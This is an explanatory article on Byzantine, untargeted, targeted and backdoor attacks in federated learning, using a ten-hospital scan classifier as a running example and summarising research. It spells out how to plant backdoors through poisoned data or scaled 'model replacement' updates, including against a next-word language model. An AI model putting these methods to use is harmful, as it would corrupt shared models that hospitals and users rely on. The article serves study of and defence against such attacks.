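# What "Byzantine" means in federated learning: naming attacks by malicious clients

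## How federated learning works and what a bad client can do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Many clients, which may be phones or whole organisations, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send the result to a central server, which combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues, who worked at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, where the messages people type could improve a keyboard's suggestions but also contain passwords and private conversations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard.

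Hospitals have a similar problem, because one hospital rarely has enough scans to train a good model, and privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe make pooling scans difficult. According to the review *Clinical AI in Radiology*, these laws allow pooling only with safeguards and formal approvals that many institutions cannot or will not arrange. Federated learning lets the scans stay where they are. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (Tölle, Garthe and colleagues, 2025) reports using it on 8,104 heart CT images from eight German university hospitals.

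Federated learning relies on clients that the server cannot supervise. Some may be faulty, and an attacker may control others. Researchers often call such clients, or their attacks, "Byzantine", a term from older work on distributed computing, but they disagree on what it covers. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), Byzantine clients "may send arbitrary weights", either to ruin the model or to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces the attacker's chosen output whenever an input has a certain feature. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Byzantine attack as "also known as untargeted poison attack", meaning one that makes the model worse in general, and treats backdoors as a separate category. So a hospital worried about backdoors cannot tell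 from the phrase "Byzantine-robust" whether a defence's designers considered them.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which determine what output it gives for each input. One of the small digit recognisers that McMahan and colleagues trained had 199,210 of them. Training means adjusting these numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on examples with known answers. Federated training does this in rounds, and a typical round goes roughly like this:

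1. The server picks the clients for the round. With phones, it samples from those that are idle, plugged in and on wi-fi. With a handful of hospitals it can simply take all of them.
2. The server sends each of these clients the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, and repeats this for one or more passes through the data.
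4. Each client sends back its new parameters, or the difference between them and the parameters it received. That difference is the client's update.
5. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model. The next round starts from there.

For a model trained on phones, Avent and colleagues put the usual number of rounds between 500 and 10,000.

McMahan and colleagues called their version of the procedure federated averaging. In terms of updates, the server computes

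$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of shared parameters at the start of round $t$, and $w_{t+1}$ is the list at the end. $K$ is the number of clients in the round. $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, which is its parameters after local training minus $w_t$. $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over all $K$ clients. Each update is weighted by $n_k/n$, so a hospital with 3,000 scans counts three times as much as one with 1,000. In the original paper, the server averages the clients' whole models with the same weights, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.

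The weights are already a small security problem, since a malicious client can overstate how much data it has. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a common variant that gives every client the same weight, $1/K$.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks need not give a network that works. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit recognisers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server sends clients the same model at the start of each round.

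### What the server cannot see

The server cannot see the clients' data because clients send only parameters. The hospital's scans stay on its own machines. However, an update depends on the data used to compute it, so it may still reveal some of that data.

Studies differ on how much an update reveals. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) examines a server that follows the rules but tries to rebuild training images by searching for ones that fit the update. It concludes that this "appears improbable" in modern set-ups. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that calculates the images directly. The attack recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128, just by observing an honestly trained network.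 Both findings can be true, because the methods differ and the second attack applies to a simpler form of training in which each client returns a single gradient per round. Still, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, seems right to advise in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* that nobody should assume the exchanged data are anonymous.

Even if some information leaks, the server ordinarily cannot inspect a client's records. Tölle and colleagues describe this problem in a setting with no attacker, where label quality can vary between hospitals and the data scientist running the training cannot inspect the labels. Some systems hide even more by using secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic methods that show the server only the combined update. This protects patients but makes bad updates harder to spot, as *CQSA* (2026) acknowledges.

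### Why one client is enough

González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, point out that a single malicious client can move an average to any value. Suppose ten clients have equal weights and, for one parameter, nine honest clients each send +1. If the tenth wants the average to be −5, it sends −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. For any other target $v$ it sends $10v - 9$, and it can do the same for every parameter in the model. Hitting the target exactly requires knowing what the others will send, but a reasonably good estimate gets the average close. Plain averaging is still common in practice. Chen and colleagues compared fourteen federated learning platforms and found no built-in security guarantee against such updates in eleven of them.

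The usual remedy is robust aggregation, in which the server replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. In the example above, it would discard the −59 and one of the +1s, giving +1. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, and Krum keeps the one update closest to its neighbours. For the trimmed mean, the server has to decide how many values to drop, and Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that underestimating the number of bad clients can lead to arbitrarily poor results. Robust rules also work best when honest updates are similar. González and colleagues note that if the clients' data differ a lot, a robust rule may discard honest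 updates as outliers. For example, the model could end up excluding updates from a hospital with unusual patients.

### Ten hospitals and five cases

Suppose that ten hospitals together train a classifier that labels scans as "tumour" or "clear". Each hospital has 1,000 labelled scans, so the server takes a plain average of their updates, giving each a weight of one tenth. Nine hospitals follow the protocol. The tenth does something different in each case.

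In the first case, an attacker who controls the tenth hospital's computer skips the training and sends a list of random numbers as the update. If they are about as large as the numbers in an honest update, the averaging shrinks them to a tenth of their size and they mostly add noise. Numbers thousands of times larger overwhelm the other nine updates and ruin the model in one round.

In case 2, the attacker flips all the client's labels to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. The attacker marks every "tumour" scan as "clear" and every "clear" scan as "tumour", then runs the normal training program. Early in training, the resulting update roughly cancels out one honest hospital's update. Later, its relative influence can grow. As the model improves, the honest hospitals have less to correct, so their updates shrink. The tenth hospital's update stays large and in the opposite direction because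 the model's predictions contradict nearly all of its flipped labels.

In case 3, the client adds images with a trigger. The attacker takes some tumour scans, puts a small white square in the bottom right corner of each, labels them "clear" and adds them to the hospital's data. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) used a trigger of this kind in its experiments. The client then trains exactly as prescribed and sends the resulting update unaltered. Most of its data are still correct, so the update helps the model with ordinary scans, but it also pushes the model towards labelling any scan with the white square "clear".

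In case 4, the attacker again trains on the images with the white square, but then multiplies the whole update by ten. The server's averaging divides it by ten, so the original update is added to the shared model in full. If the shared model has nearly stopped changing, the other nine updates are small, and the new shared model is almost a copy of the attacker's own. *Resilient Federated Chain* gives the general factor as $n/\eta$, where $n$ is the number of clients (not the number of examples, as above) and $\eta$ is a multiplier that the server applies to the average. With ten clients and $\eta = 1$, the factor is ten.

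In case 5, a memory fault, not an attacker, scrambles the tenth hospital's update before it is sent, and nobody at the hospital knows. McMahan and colleagues already listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the problems a deployed system must handle, but left the problem outside the scope of their paper. The scrambled update could be identical to the random numbers in case 1, and the server then could not tell a broken machine from an attacker.

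Accuracy is the share of ordinary test scans that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test scans with the trigger that get the output the attacker wanted. In this example, it is the share of tumour scans with a white square that the model labels "clear". A model can score high on both, so a hospital that checks only accuracy may miss the planted rule.

Dao and colleagues measured attacks like those in cases 3 and 4 under plain averaging, using a standard collection of small photographs and an attacker who controlled a tenth of the clients. In one test, the malicious clients trained on images with a fixed trigger whenever the server picked them, and the attack success rate averaged 58.2 per cent over the last thirty rounds of the attack. In another, they all took part in a single round and enlarged their updates, and the rate was 99.4 per cent. Enlarging the updates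 probably explains much of the gap, but putting all the malicious clients into the same round may also have contributed.

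## Untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks

The attacker in case 2 wants a classifier that performs poorly, while the attacker in case 3 wants one that performs well except for a single planted mistake. Researchers usually sort attacks by this goal into what are commonly called untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks. The term "untargeted" is fairly settled, but some researchers use "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms and others distinguish them.

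### The three goals as formulas

Let $w$ be the parameters of the shared model after training, $f_w(x)$ the label the model gives an input $x$, and $y$ the correct label. $P[A]$ is the share of test inputs for which $A$ is true, and $P[A \mid B]$ is the same share counted only among inputs for which $B$ is true. The attacker influences $w$ through the malicious clients' updates.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker chooses those updates to

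$$\text{minimise}\quad P[f_w(x)=y]$$

which is simply the model's accuracy. Attackers often maximise the average loss instead, because the loss changes smoothly with the parameters and so gives them a gradient to follow.

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a set of inputs $S$ and a wrong label $t$, and tries to

$$\text{maximise}\quad P[f_w(x)=t \mid x \in S]\quad\text{while keeping}\quad P[f_w(x)=y \mid x \notin S]\ \ge\ a$$

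Here $a$ is an accuracy close to that of an unattacked model. $S$ can be as small as one input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attack that makes a speech recogniser mishear one person saying one particular digit.

In a backdoor attack with a trigger, the attacker picks a change $T$, such as adding a white square to the corner of an image, and tries to

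$$\text{maximise}\quad P[f_w(T(x))=t \mid y \ne t]\quad\text{while keeping}\quad P[f_w(x)=y]\ \ge\ a$$

The second condition now covers every ordinary input, because the attacker wants mistakes only on inputs with the trigger.

Cases 3 and 4 are backdoor attacks with the same $T$ and $t$, and differ only in method. Case 2 is untargeted, since the attacker flips the labels to lower overall accuracy. Case 1 is probably untargeted too, because random numbers are not aimed at any particular input or label, but a client could also send them to get paid for taking part without doing any training. Case 5 is a memory fault, so it has no goal. None of the five is a targeted attack without a trigger, such as an attempt to make one particular patient's scans come out as "clear" with nothing added to them.

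### How to tell whether an attack worked

Chen and colleagues measure the damage from an untargeted attack as the accuracy of a model trained without the attack minus the accuracy of one trained with it. They average this difference over the last tenth of the rounds because the damage can vary between rounds. For a backdoor attack, they average the success rate over the same rounds and report how much it varies, so that a single lucky round does not count as a success.

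To calculate the attack success rate, *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) counts only test inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's label, which is why the formula above has the condition $y \ne t$. Without this condition, even a useless attack can score above zero. In one experiment in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), an attack that failed completely still scored 10 per cent because the attacker's label was "bird" and a tenth of the photographs showed birds.

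It also helps to know the success rate before the attack. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, trained a model to recognise ten kinds of sketch. Without an attack, the model gave the attacker's label to 0.42 per cent of sketches with the trigger. The starting rate can be much higher. Dao and colleagues tested triggers that the attacker computes to suit the current model, and some of these fooled it up to 60 per cent of the time before any malicious client had sent an update, when the model had no backdoor yet.

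### Trigger backdoors and semantic backdoors

The white square works only if somebody adds it to a scan when the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the semantic backdoor, which needs no change to the input. For example, a model might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, or a phone keyboard might suggest a brand name after a certain phrase. An ordinary user may set off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

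The attacker can choose a feature that occurs naturally, such as a car colour, in which case strangers will often trigger the mistake. Choosing a feature that only the attacker can supply, such as an unusual hat, lets the attacker control when the mistake happens. In the hospital example, a semantic backdoor might make the classifier label a tumour scan "clear" whenever the patient has a pacemaker.

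*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) groups semantic triggers with physical ones, such as eyeglasses or a scarf worn by the person being photographed. This grouping fits the 2018 definition, since nobody edits the photograph.

The formula for a semantic backdoor has no $T$. The attacker wants the label $t$ for every input with the chosen feature, so $S$ is the set of those inputs, and the objective is the one given above for a targeted attack. This is one reason the names "targeted" and "backdoor" overlap.

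Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered semantic backdoors the more powerful kind. They argued that an attacker who can edit the input at the time of use hardly needs a backdoor, and could instead make an adversarial example, an input altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The 60 per cent that Dao and colleagues measured before any poisoning partly supports this argument, but poisoning raised the strongest of their computed triggers to 100 per cent, so the backdoor still made the attack more effective.

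### "Targeted" in work on adversarial examples

"Targeted" has a different meaning in the literature on adversarial examples. There, an untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong label, and a targeted attack a particular one. Avent and colleagues warn readers about this difference in a footnote to their 2019 survey.

In federated learning, "targeted" describes which inputs the model gets wrong, while in work on adversarial examples it describes which wrong answer the model gives. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) calls the first property "attack specificity" and the second "error specificity". Suppose an attacker wants a model with ten labels to call every photograph a bird. This attack is untargeted in the federated sense, because it affects all inputs, but targeted in the other sense, because the attacker has chosen which wrong answer the model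 gives. With only two labels, as in the hospital example, each input has only one possible wrong answer, so error specificity no longer matters.

### Model replacement, 2018

Before 2018, backdoor attacks mostly worked by corrupting training data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this works poorly in federated learning, because averaging cancels most of one client's contribution and the rest soon fades from the shared model. Their alternative, model replacement, is the idea behind case 4. The attacker trains a complete model with the backdoor in it, then works out which update would make the server replace the shared model with the backdoored one.

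In their set-up, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Delta_k$$

where $n$ is the number of clients in the whole system, $m$ is the number taking part in the round and $\eta$ is the server's multiplier. Call the attacker's model $X$. Setting $w_{t+1}=X$ and solving for the attacker's own update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{others}}\Delta_k \ \approx\ \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t)$$

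The attacker does not know the other clients' updates, but can ignore them late in training, when they largely cancel out. Early in training, the updates are large, so this approximation is less accurate. An attacker who does not know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise the scaling factor a little each round and check whether the backdoor works. The attack still works well if the factor is somewhat too small.

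The attacker's model must also perform well on its ordinary task, so the attacker starts from the current shared model and mixes ordinary examples with the backdoored ones. In the photograph experiment, 20 of the 64 images in each batch had the backdoor.

That experiment used a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The backdoor made the model label certain cars as birds. The cars were green in one version, had racing stripes in another, and were in front of a striped wall in a third. The second experiment used a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, with 83,293 Reddit users as the clients and 100 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

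In the single-shot version, one malicious client took part in one round. The attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100 per cent, and the shared model's accuracy on the ordinary task did not fall. Corrupted data alone failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. After the single-shot attack, the backdoor faded at a speed that depended on what it was. A backdoor that used a common phrase, such as "like driving", faded faster, probably because honest users' posts kept correcting it, but it still worked for more than 20 rounds.

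The researchers also let the attacker control several clients for 100 rounds. The paper's introduction reports that, with 80,000 participants in the word-prediction task, 8 malicious ones using model replacement were enough for an attack success rate of 50 per cent, while data poisoning needed 400. The results section puts the data-poisoning figure at 2.5 per cent of participants, which would be about 2,000.

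The 100 per cent result for photographs comes from testing each backdoor on rotated and cropped copies of only three held-out photographs. The researchers also arranged the data so that only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature, so no honest client could train the model to classify green cars as cars. According to the paper, the attack also works without this arrangement, but the backdoor does not last as long.

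*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested backdoor attacks using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, but honest clients also held correctly labelled 7s from the same people. With no defence, the attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious clients and declined when this share fell below 1 per cent. The attack also became harder as the attacker targeted more people's 7s.

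### How well backdoors work now

Backdoors still work against plain averaging, but how well and for how long varies widely. Dao and colleagues showed this variation in a benchmark where an attacker controlled a tenth of the clients and attacked for 300 rounds, whenever the server picked them. They then continued honest training for another 300 rounds and measured how long the attack success rate stayed above 50 per cent.

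| Type of backdoor | Photographs: success (%) | Photographs: rounds survived | Handwriting: success (%) | Handwriting: rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2 | 263 | 65.2 | 48 |
| Pattern split among malicious clients | 37.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Unusual images, no added pattern | 46.6 | 0 | 91.6 | 198 |
| Computed pattern (A3FL) | 96.9 | 299 | 60.1 | 40 |
| Computed pattern (IBA) | 100.0 | 299 | 97.6 | 299 |

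The two computed patterns had the highest success rates on photographs, and IBA also lasted longest on handwriting. A figure of 299 means that the backdoor was still working when the experiment ended, so it could have lasted much longer. When the server used a large multiplier $\eta$, the model learned a fixed-pattern backdoor faster than with a small one, but also forgot it faster once the attack stopped.

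Model replacement has continued to work against plain averaging. The single-round test with enlarged updates gave 99.4 per cent on photographs and 87.6 per cent on handwriting.

Chen and colleagues think that most published results exaggerate the danger, since real attackers rarely control many clients and cannot decide when the server picks them. They let the attacker control between 1 and 10 per cent of the clients, picked clients at random, banned enlarged updates and made the clients differ in data, speed and connection quality. Several attacks had come close to 100 per cent success on many datasets under ideal conditions. Under the stricter conditions, several still did well on photographs and text, but results on tables of records were mixed. On the Texas100 dataset, an attack using unusual inputs stayed effective while three others did much worse. One of the three was model replacement,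 whose poor result is unsurprising because its main step is enlarging updates. On the Purchase100 dataset, one attack reached a high success rate at a setting where ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice straight away.

The success of a backdoor attack also depends on how much of the model the clients train. Perifanis and Pavlidis started from a trained model and let ten clients retrain only its last layer, about 1 per cent of the parameters. With one malicious client, the trigger success rate was 0.73 per cent, barely above the 0.42 per cent without an attack. It rose to 21.9 per cent with three malicious clients and 31.3 per cent with five. The rates were still rising when training stopped after 50 rounds, so a longer attack would probably have succeeded more often.

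A backdoor that reaches a high peak does not necessarily last. *STAIN-FL* (2026) compares continuous poisoning with sparse poisoning. Under plain averaging, the continuous attacks peaked at 77.1 per cent on average and the sparse ones at 56.7 per cent. But in one configuration, the continuous backdoor settled below 25 per cent within 53 rounds of the attack's end, while the sparse one took 250 rounds. A hospital that tests for a backdoor only at its peak could therefore underestimate the more persistent attack.

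### Are "targeted" and "backdoor" the same thing?

Avent and colleagues write "targeted attacks, or backdoor attacks" and define them as attacks that change the model's behaviour on a minority of examples while keeping good accuracy on the rest. Sun and colleagues likewise describe targeted attacks as "often referred to as backdoor attacks". Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, list targeted attacks, semantic backdoors and backdoors with an artificial trigger as separate classes. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of all three papers, so the difference in terms is hardly a dispute between opposing groups of researchers.

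The case for giving targeted and backdoor attacks one name is that they pose the same problem for whoever runs the system. The model looks fine on ordinary tests, and nobody knows in advance which inputs to check. The case for two names is that a trigger lets the attacker choose inputs on demand. Someone who has trained the model to respond to the white square can add it to any tumour scan and have the model label that scan "clear", whereas a targeted attack on one patient's scans is useless for any other patient. Goldblum and colleagues separate attacks that need only access to training from backdoors, which also need a trigger at the time of use. Applied strictly, their rule would make the green-car attack an ordinary targeted attack, although its inventors call it a backdoor.

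Label flipping is a good test of the two usages because the technique alone does not show whether an attack is targeted. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, describes three versions: replacing a label with a random one, reversing the order of the labels, and changing a label to one the attacker has chosen. With two labels, as in case 2, reversing the order swaps them. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) classes random flipping as untargeted and flipping meant to cause a specific error as targeted. Chen and colleagues put label flipping among Byzantine attacks, which they equate with untargeted ones.

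In the version that changes one class into another, Perifanis and Pavlidis had malicious clients relabel every circle as a donut without changing the pictures. When all ten clients did this, the model classified 97.8 per cent of circles as donuts, and overall accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points. When three clients holding 64 per cent of the circles did it, the model classified 12.6 per cent of circles as donuts. In another run, a different set of five clients did it, holding only 21 per cent of the circles, and the attack had no measurable effect.

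This attack is targeted under any of the federated learning definitions above. The attacker chooses the inputs (the circles) and the wrong label, and the other nine classes are mostly unaffected. The attack isn't hidden, since every circle sets it off and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal it at once, so treating "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms would wrongly make it a backdoor. In the same study, the trigger backdoor reduced accuracy by at most 0.8 points, even when every client was malicious. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, also treats label flipping and backdoors as separate techniques and notes that backdoors are harder to detect.

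It therefore seems best to call a backdoor one kind of targeted attack, and to reserve "backdoor" for attacks in which a particular feature triggers the mistake. One objection comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who describe artificial-trigger backdoors as "indiscriminate" because any input can carry the trigger. Whether that description fits depends on whether one counts the inputs that could carry the trigger or those that do. A white square can be added to any scan, but the attacker wants mistakes only on scans that already have one, which are a small and definite set.

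### Where the goals run into each other

Avent and colleagues also describe "a kind of continuum" between targeted and untargeted attacks. In one of their examples, an attacker ruins the model for everyone except a small group, which begins to look like a targeted attack because the model works much better for some inputs than for others. In the other, an attacker targets a feature that turns out to be present in every test input and so produces an untargeted attack, perhaps unintentionally.

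In the second, stronger example, every scanner in the ten hospitals already prints a white square in the corner of its images, so adding the trigger changes nothing and $T(x)=x$ for every scan. The attacker's two conditions then contradict each other, because the model cannot call tumour scans "clear" and also label ordinary scans correctly. If the attack succeeds, the model misses tumours everywhere. The attack would also be much harder to carry out, because the nine honest hospitals would train the model to do the opposite on their own marked scans.

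The example with a spared group is less convincing. An attack that wrecks the classifier for nine hospitals and leaves it working for the tenth is selective, but a targeted attacker wants the model to stay accurate outside the target, and this attack destroys that accuracy. The nine hospitals would notice the damage as they would after any other untargeted attack.

Attacks still vary continuously in how many inputs they affect. If the chosen set makes up a share $p$ of all test inputs, and the attack turns a share $s$ of that set from right to wrong, accuracy falls by about $p \times s$. For the circles, $p$ was 0.1 and $s$ was about 0.978, which predicts a fall of 9.8 points, close to the 9.7 that Perifanis and Pavlidis measured. The formula has no threshold in $p$, so any boundary between "some inputs" and "the whole model" will be somewhat arbitrary.

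An attack can make a model useless even when $p$ is small. Suppose that only two scans in a hundred show a tumour, and an attacker makes an otherwise perfect classifier label both "clear". The classifier is still 98 per cent accurate, and the attack counts as targeted under the formulas. But the model no longer finds any tumours, which was its whole purpose for the hospital.

Some attacks in the middle of the continuum could go under either name, but the distinction still matters because a hospital has to look for the attacks at each end in different ways. At one end, the attacker wants general damage, which a test on ordinary scans can reveal. At the other, the attacker needs the model to classify ordinary scans correctly, so the same test can pass a model that mislabels every tumour scan containing a white square.

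## Data poisoning and model poisoning

The attackers in cases 3 and 4 want to plant the same backdoor. In case 3 the attacker changes only the hospital's data, while in case 4 the attacker also changes the update before sending it. An attack through the training data is called data poisoning, and an attack through the training procedure or the update is called model poisoning.

### What the attacker controls

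Let $\text{Train}(w_t, D)$ be the parameters that the server's training program produces when it starts from the shared parameters $w_t$ and runs on a dataset $D$. An honest client with data $D$ sends the update

$$\Delta = \text{Train}(w_t, D) - w_t$$

In data poisoning, the attacker replaces $D$ with some other dataset $D'$, but the program still runs as prescribed:

$$\Delta = \text{Train}(w_t, D') - w_t$$

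In model poisoning, the attacker can send any $\Delta$ at all, whether or not the program could have produced it.

These attacks require different kinds of access. Someone using a phone keyboard can poison its data by typing misleading messages, but they would have to take over the software to send arbitrary numbers. In a hospital, a technician who labels scans could carry out the attack in case 3 but probably not the one in case 4. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues point out in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that an attacker may therefore be able to poison the data of many more clients than they could fully control.

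Cases 2 and 3 are data poisoning, because the attacker changes labels or adds images but doesn't change the program. Cases 1 and 4 are model poisoning, because the client sends random numbers without training in case 1 and multiplies its update by ten in case 4. The memory fault in case 5 changes the update in the same way as case 1, but "poisoning" is the wrong word for it because nobody is attacking.

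### Why model poisoning is at least as powerful

Suppose a data-poisoning attack with some dataset $D'$ works against a certain server. An attacker who controls the same client's updates can copy it as follows:

1. The client receives $w_t$ from the server, as usual.
2. The attacker runs the server's own program on $D'$.
3. The client sends the result unaltered.
4. The server now has exactly the updates it would have had under data poisoning, so it computes the same new shared model, and the attacker repeats the steps in the next round.

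The argument works for any aggregation rule, because the server receives the same inputs either way. A defence that stops every model-poisoning attack therefore also stops every data-poisoning attack by the same clients. However, one client with a corrupted update is not necessarily worse than a hundred clients with corrupted data.

Model poisoning is not always stronger than data poisoning. For example, the label flipping in case 2 can do more damage than sign flipping, a common form of model poisoning in which a client trains honestly and then reverses the sign of every number in its update. Suppose the classifier gives a tumour scan a probability $p$ of showing a tumour. With the usual loss for two labels, the scan's gradient is proportional to $p - y$, where $y$ is 1 if the label is "tumour" and 0 if it is "clear". At the start of training, when $p$ is about 0.5, an honest client gets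 −0.5 and a client with flipped labels gets +0.5, the same as sign flipping would give. Once the model has learned to give the scan a probability of 0.9, the honest value is −0.1. Sign flipping turns this into +0.1, but label flipping gives +0.9, which is nine times as large.

### Can poisoned data imitate any update?

Model poisoning is strictly more powerful than data poisoning only if it can achieve something that data poisoning cannot. For a single update, whether it can depends on the loss function and on what data the client may use.

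In linear regression, a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts a number $\theta^\top x$ from an input $x$. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is $(\theta^\top x - y)\,x$, and an attacker can produce any gradient $g$ with one invented example. The attacker sets $x = g$ and $y = \theta^\top g - 1$, so the error is 1 and the gradient is $g$. For instance, suppose the model has one parameter, $\theta = 2$, and a client makes one training step with a learning rate of 1. To send the −59 from the earlier averaging example, the client needs a gradient of 59. It can get this gradient by training on $x = 59$ and $y = 117$, because the model predicts 118 and the error is 1.

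The tumour classifier is harder to manipulate this way. One of its parameters is a constant that it adds to every scan's score, and the gradient for this constant is $p - y$, which lies between −1 and 1 for any scan and label. If the client takes 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, no dataset can change the constant by more than 5, but an attacker who controls the update can still send −59.

Within one round, model poisoning can give the attacker more options than data poisoning. But the attacker cares about the final model, and small changes to the model add up over many rounds. Three theoretical papers examine how much these extra options matter over a whole training run.

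### The 2022 equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one kind of federated learning it doesn't matter at all. They studied personalised federated learning, where each client has a model of its own and the server keeps a shared one. Training minimises

$$\sum_k \Big( L_k(\theta_k, D_k) + \lambda\,\lVert \rho - \theta_k \rVert^2 \Big)$$

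Here $\theta_k$ is client $k$'s own model, $L_k$ is its loss on its data $D_k$, and $\rho$ is the shared model. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the shared model and the clients' models are pulled toward each other. In each round, client $k$ sends the gradient of its second term, $2\lambda(\rho - \theta_k)$, and the server moves $\rho$ against the sum of these gradients. A malicious client can send any gradient.

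According to the theorem, if one client can drive the shared model to some target by sending false gradients, it can also bring the model as close as it wants to that target with a fixed poisoned dataset. The reverse holds too. The proof shows how to build the dataset:

1. Let $g$ be the value at which the false gradients settle, and $\rho^*$ the target. The shared model can only come to rest at $\rho^*$ if the honest clients' gradients there add up to $-g$.
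2. The attacker finds a client model $\theta$ that would produce the gradient $g$ honestly. Solving $2\lambda(\rho^* - \theta) = g$ gives $\theta = \rho^* - g/(2\lambda)$.
3. The attacker invents many inputs, labels them with the model $\theta$, and lets the client train as prescribed. With enough of these examples, the client's own model approaches $\theta$ and the shared model approaches $\rho^*$.

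The theorem assumes convex losses, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. It also assumes that the server's learning rate is constant, that the false gradients converge, and that any client with enough data consistent with a model eventually gets that model. Linear and logistic regression meet the last condition, which the authors call local PAC* learning.

They tested the construction on handwritten digits, with ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted a model that classifies every digit as the next one, and 9 as 0. The attack succeeded with 2,000 poisoned images, about 3.3 per cent of the honest clients' total. However, these images had pixel values outside the normal range, which a simple check would catch. Another version with valid pixels was equally effective but needed far more images.

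Equivalent attacks can also both be weak. When the researchers replaced the squared distance in the formula with the unsquared distance, which limits each client's influence, their gradient attack failed to take over the model. The theorem also covers this variant, so poisoned data cannot get around the limit.

The result covers only cases where the server adds up the gradients with no robust aggregation rule and the model meets the local PAC* condition. Deep networks generally fail this condition because different parameters can compute the same function. The authors suggest that the theory still applies to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, but the attacker must then be able to create an image that produces any chosen set of values just before that layer. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) leaves out these conditions when it reports that the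 two types of attack are "in fact equivalent".

### Equal worst-case error on honest data

A server with a robust rule may still pay a price for guarding against arbitrary updates when the real danger is bad data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked how high that price is. They first worked out the smallest error that any training method can guarantee when $q$ of $n$ clients have poisoned data. They then showed that a method using the trimmed mean achieves an error of the same order even when those $q$ clients send arbitrary updates. Up to constant factors, both errors are

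$$\frac{q}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\zeta^2$ limits how much the honest clients' gradients differ from their average, and $\mu$ measures how quickly the gradient grows as the loss rises above its minimum.

Poisoned data alone can do a lot of harm, as a simple example shows. Suppose ten hospitals want to estimate the average of some measurement. Nine have data with the value 0 and the tenth has data with the value 18. If the tenth hospital made up its data, the average across the honest hospitals is 0. But if the tenth is honest and has unusual patients, and one of the other nine replaced its real data with zeros, that average is 18/9 = 2. The server receives the same updates in both situations, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 1 in one of them. Checking the hospitals' calculations would not help, because every hospital ran the training program correctly.

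This result holds even for nonconvex losses, provided the gradient changes smoothly and is small only near the minimum. It also requires limits on the noise in honest clients' gradients and on the differences between clients, and the share of malicious clients must be below half by some fixed margin. The authors also compared how fast training reaches this error. The speeds match only when the loss curves about equally in all directions, though the authors conjecture that their upper bound is the best possible in general.

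The paper also considers attacks that corrupt some of the records at every client. When data differ a lot from client to client, corrupting all the records at a tenth of the clients does more damage than corrupting a tenth of the records at every client.

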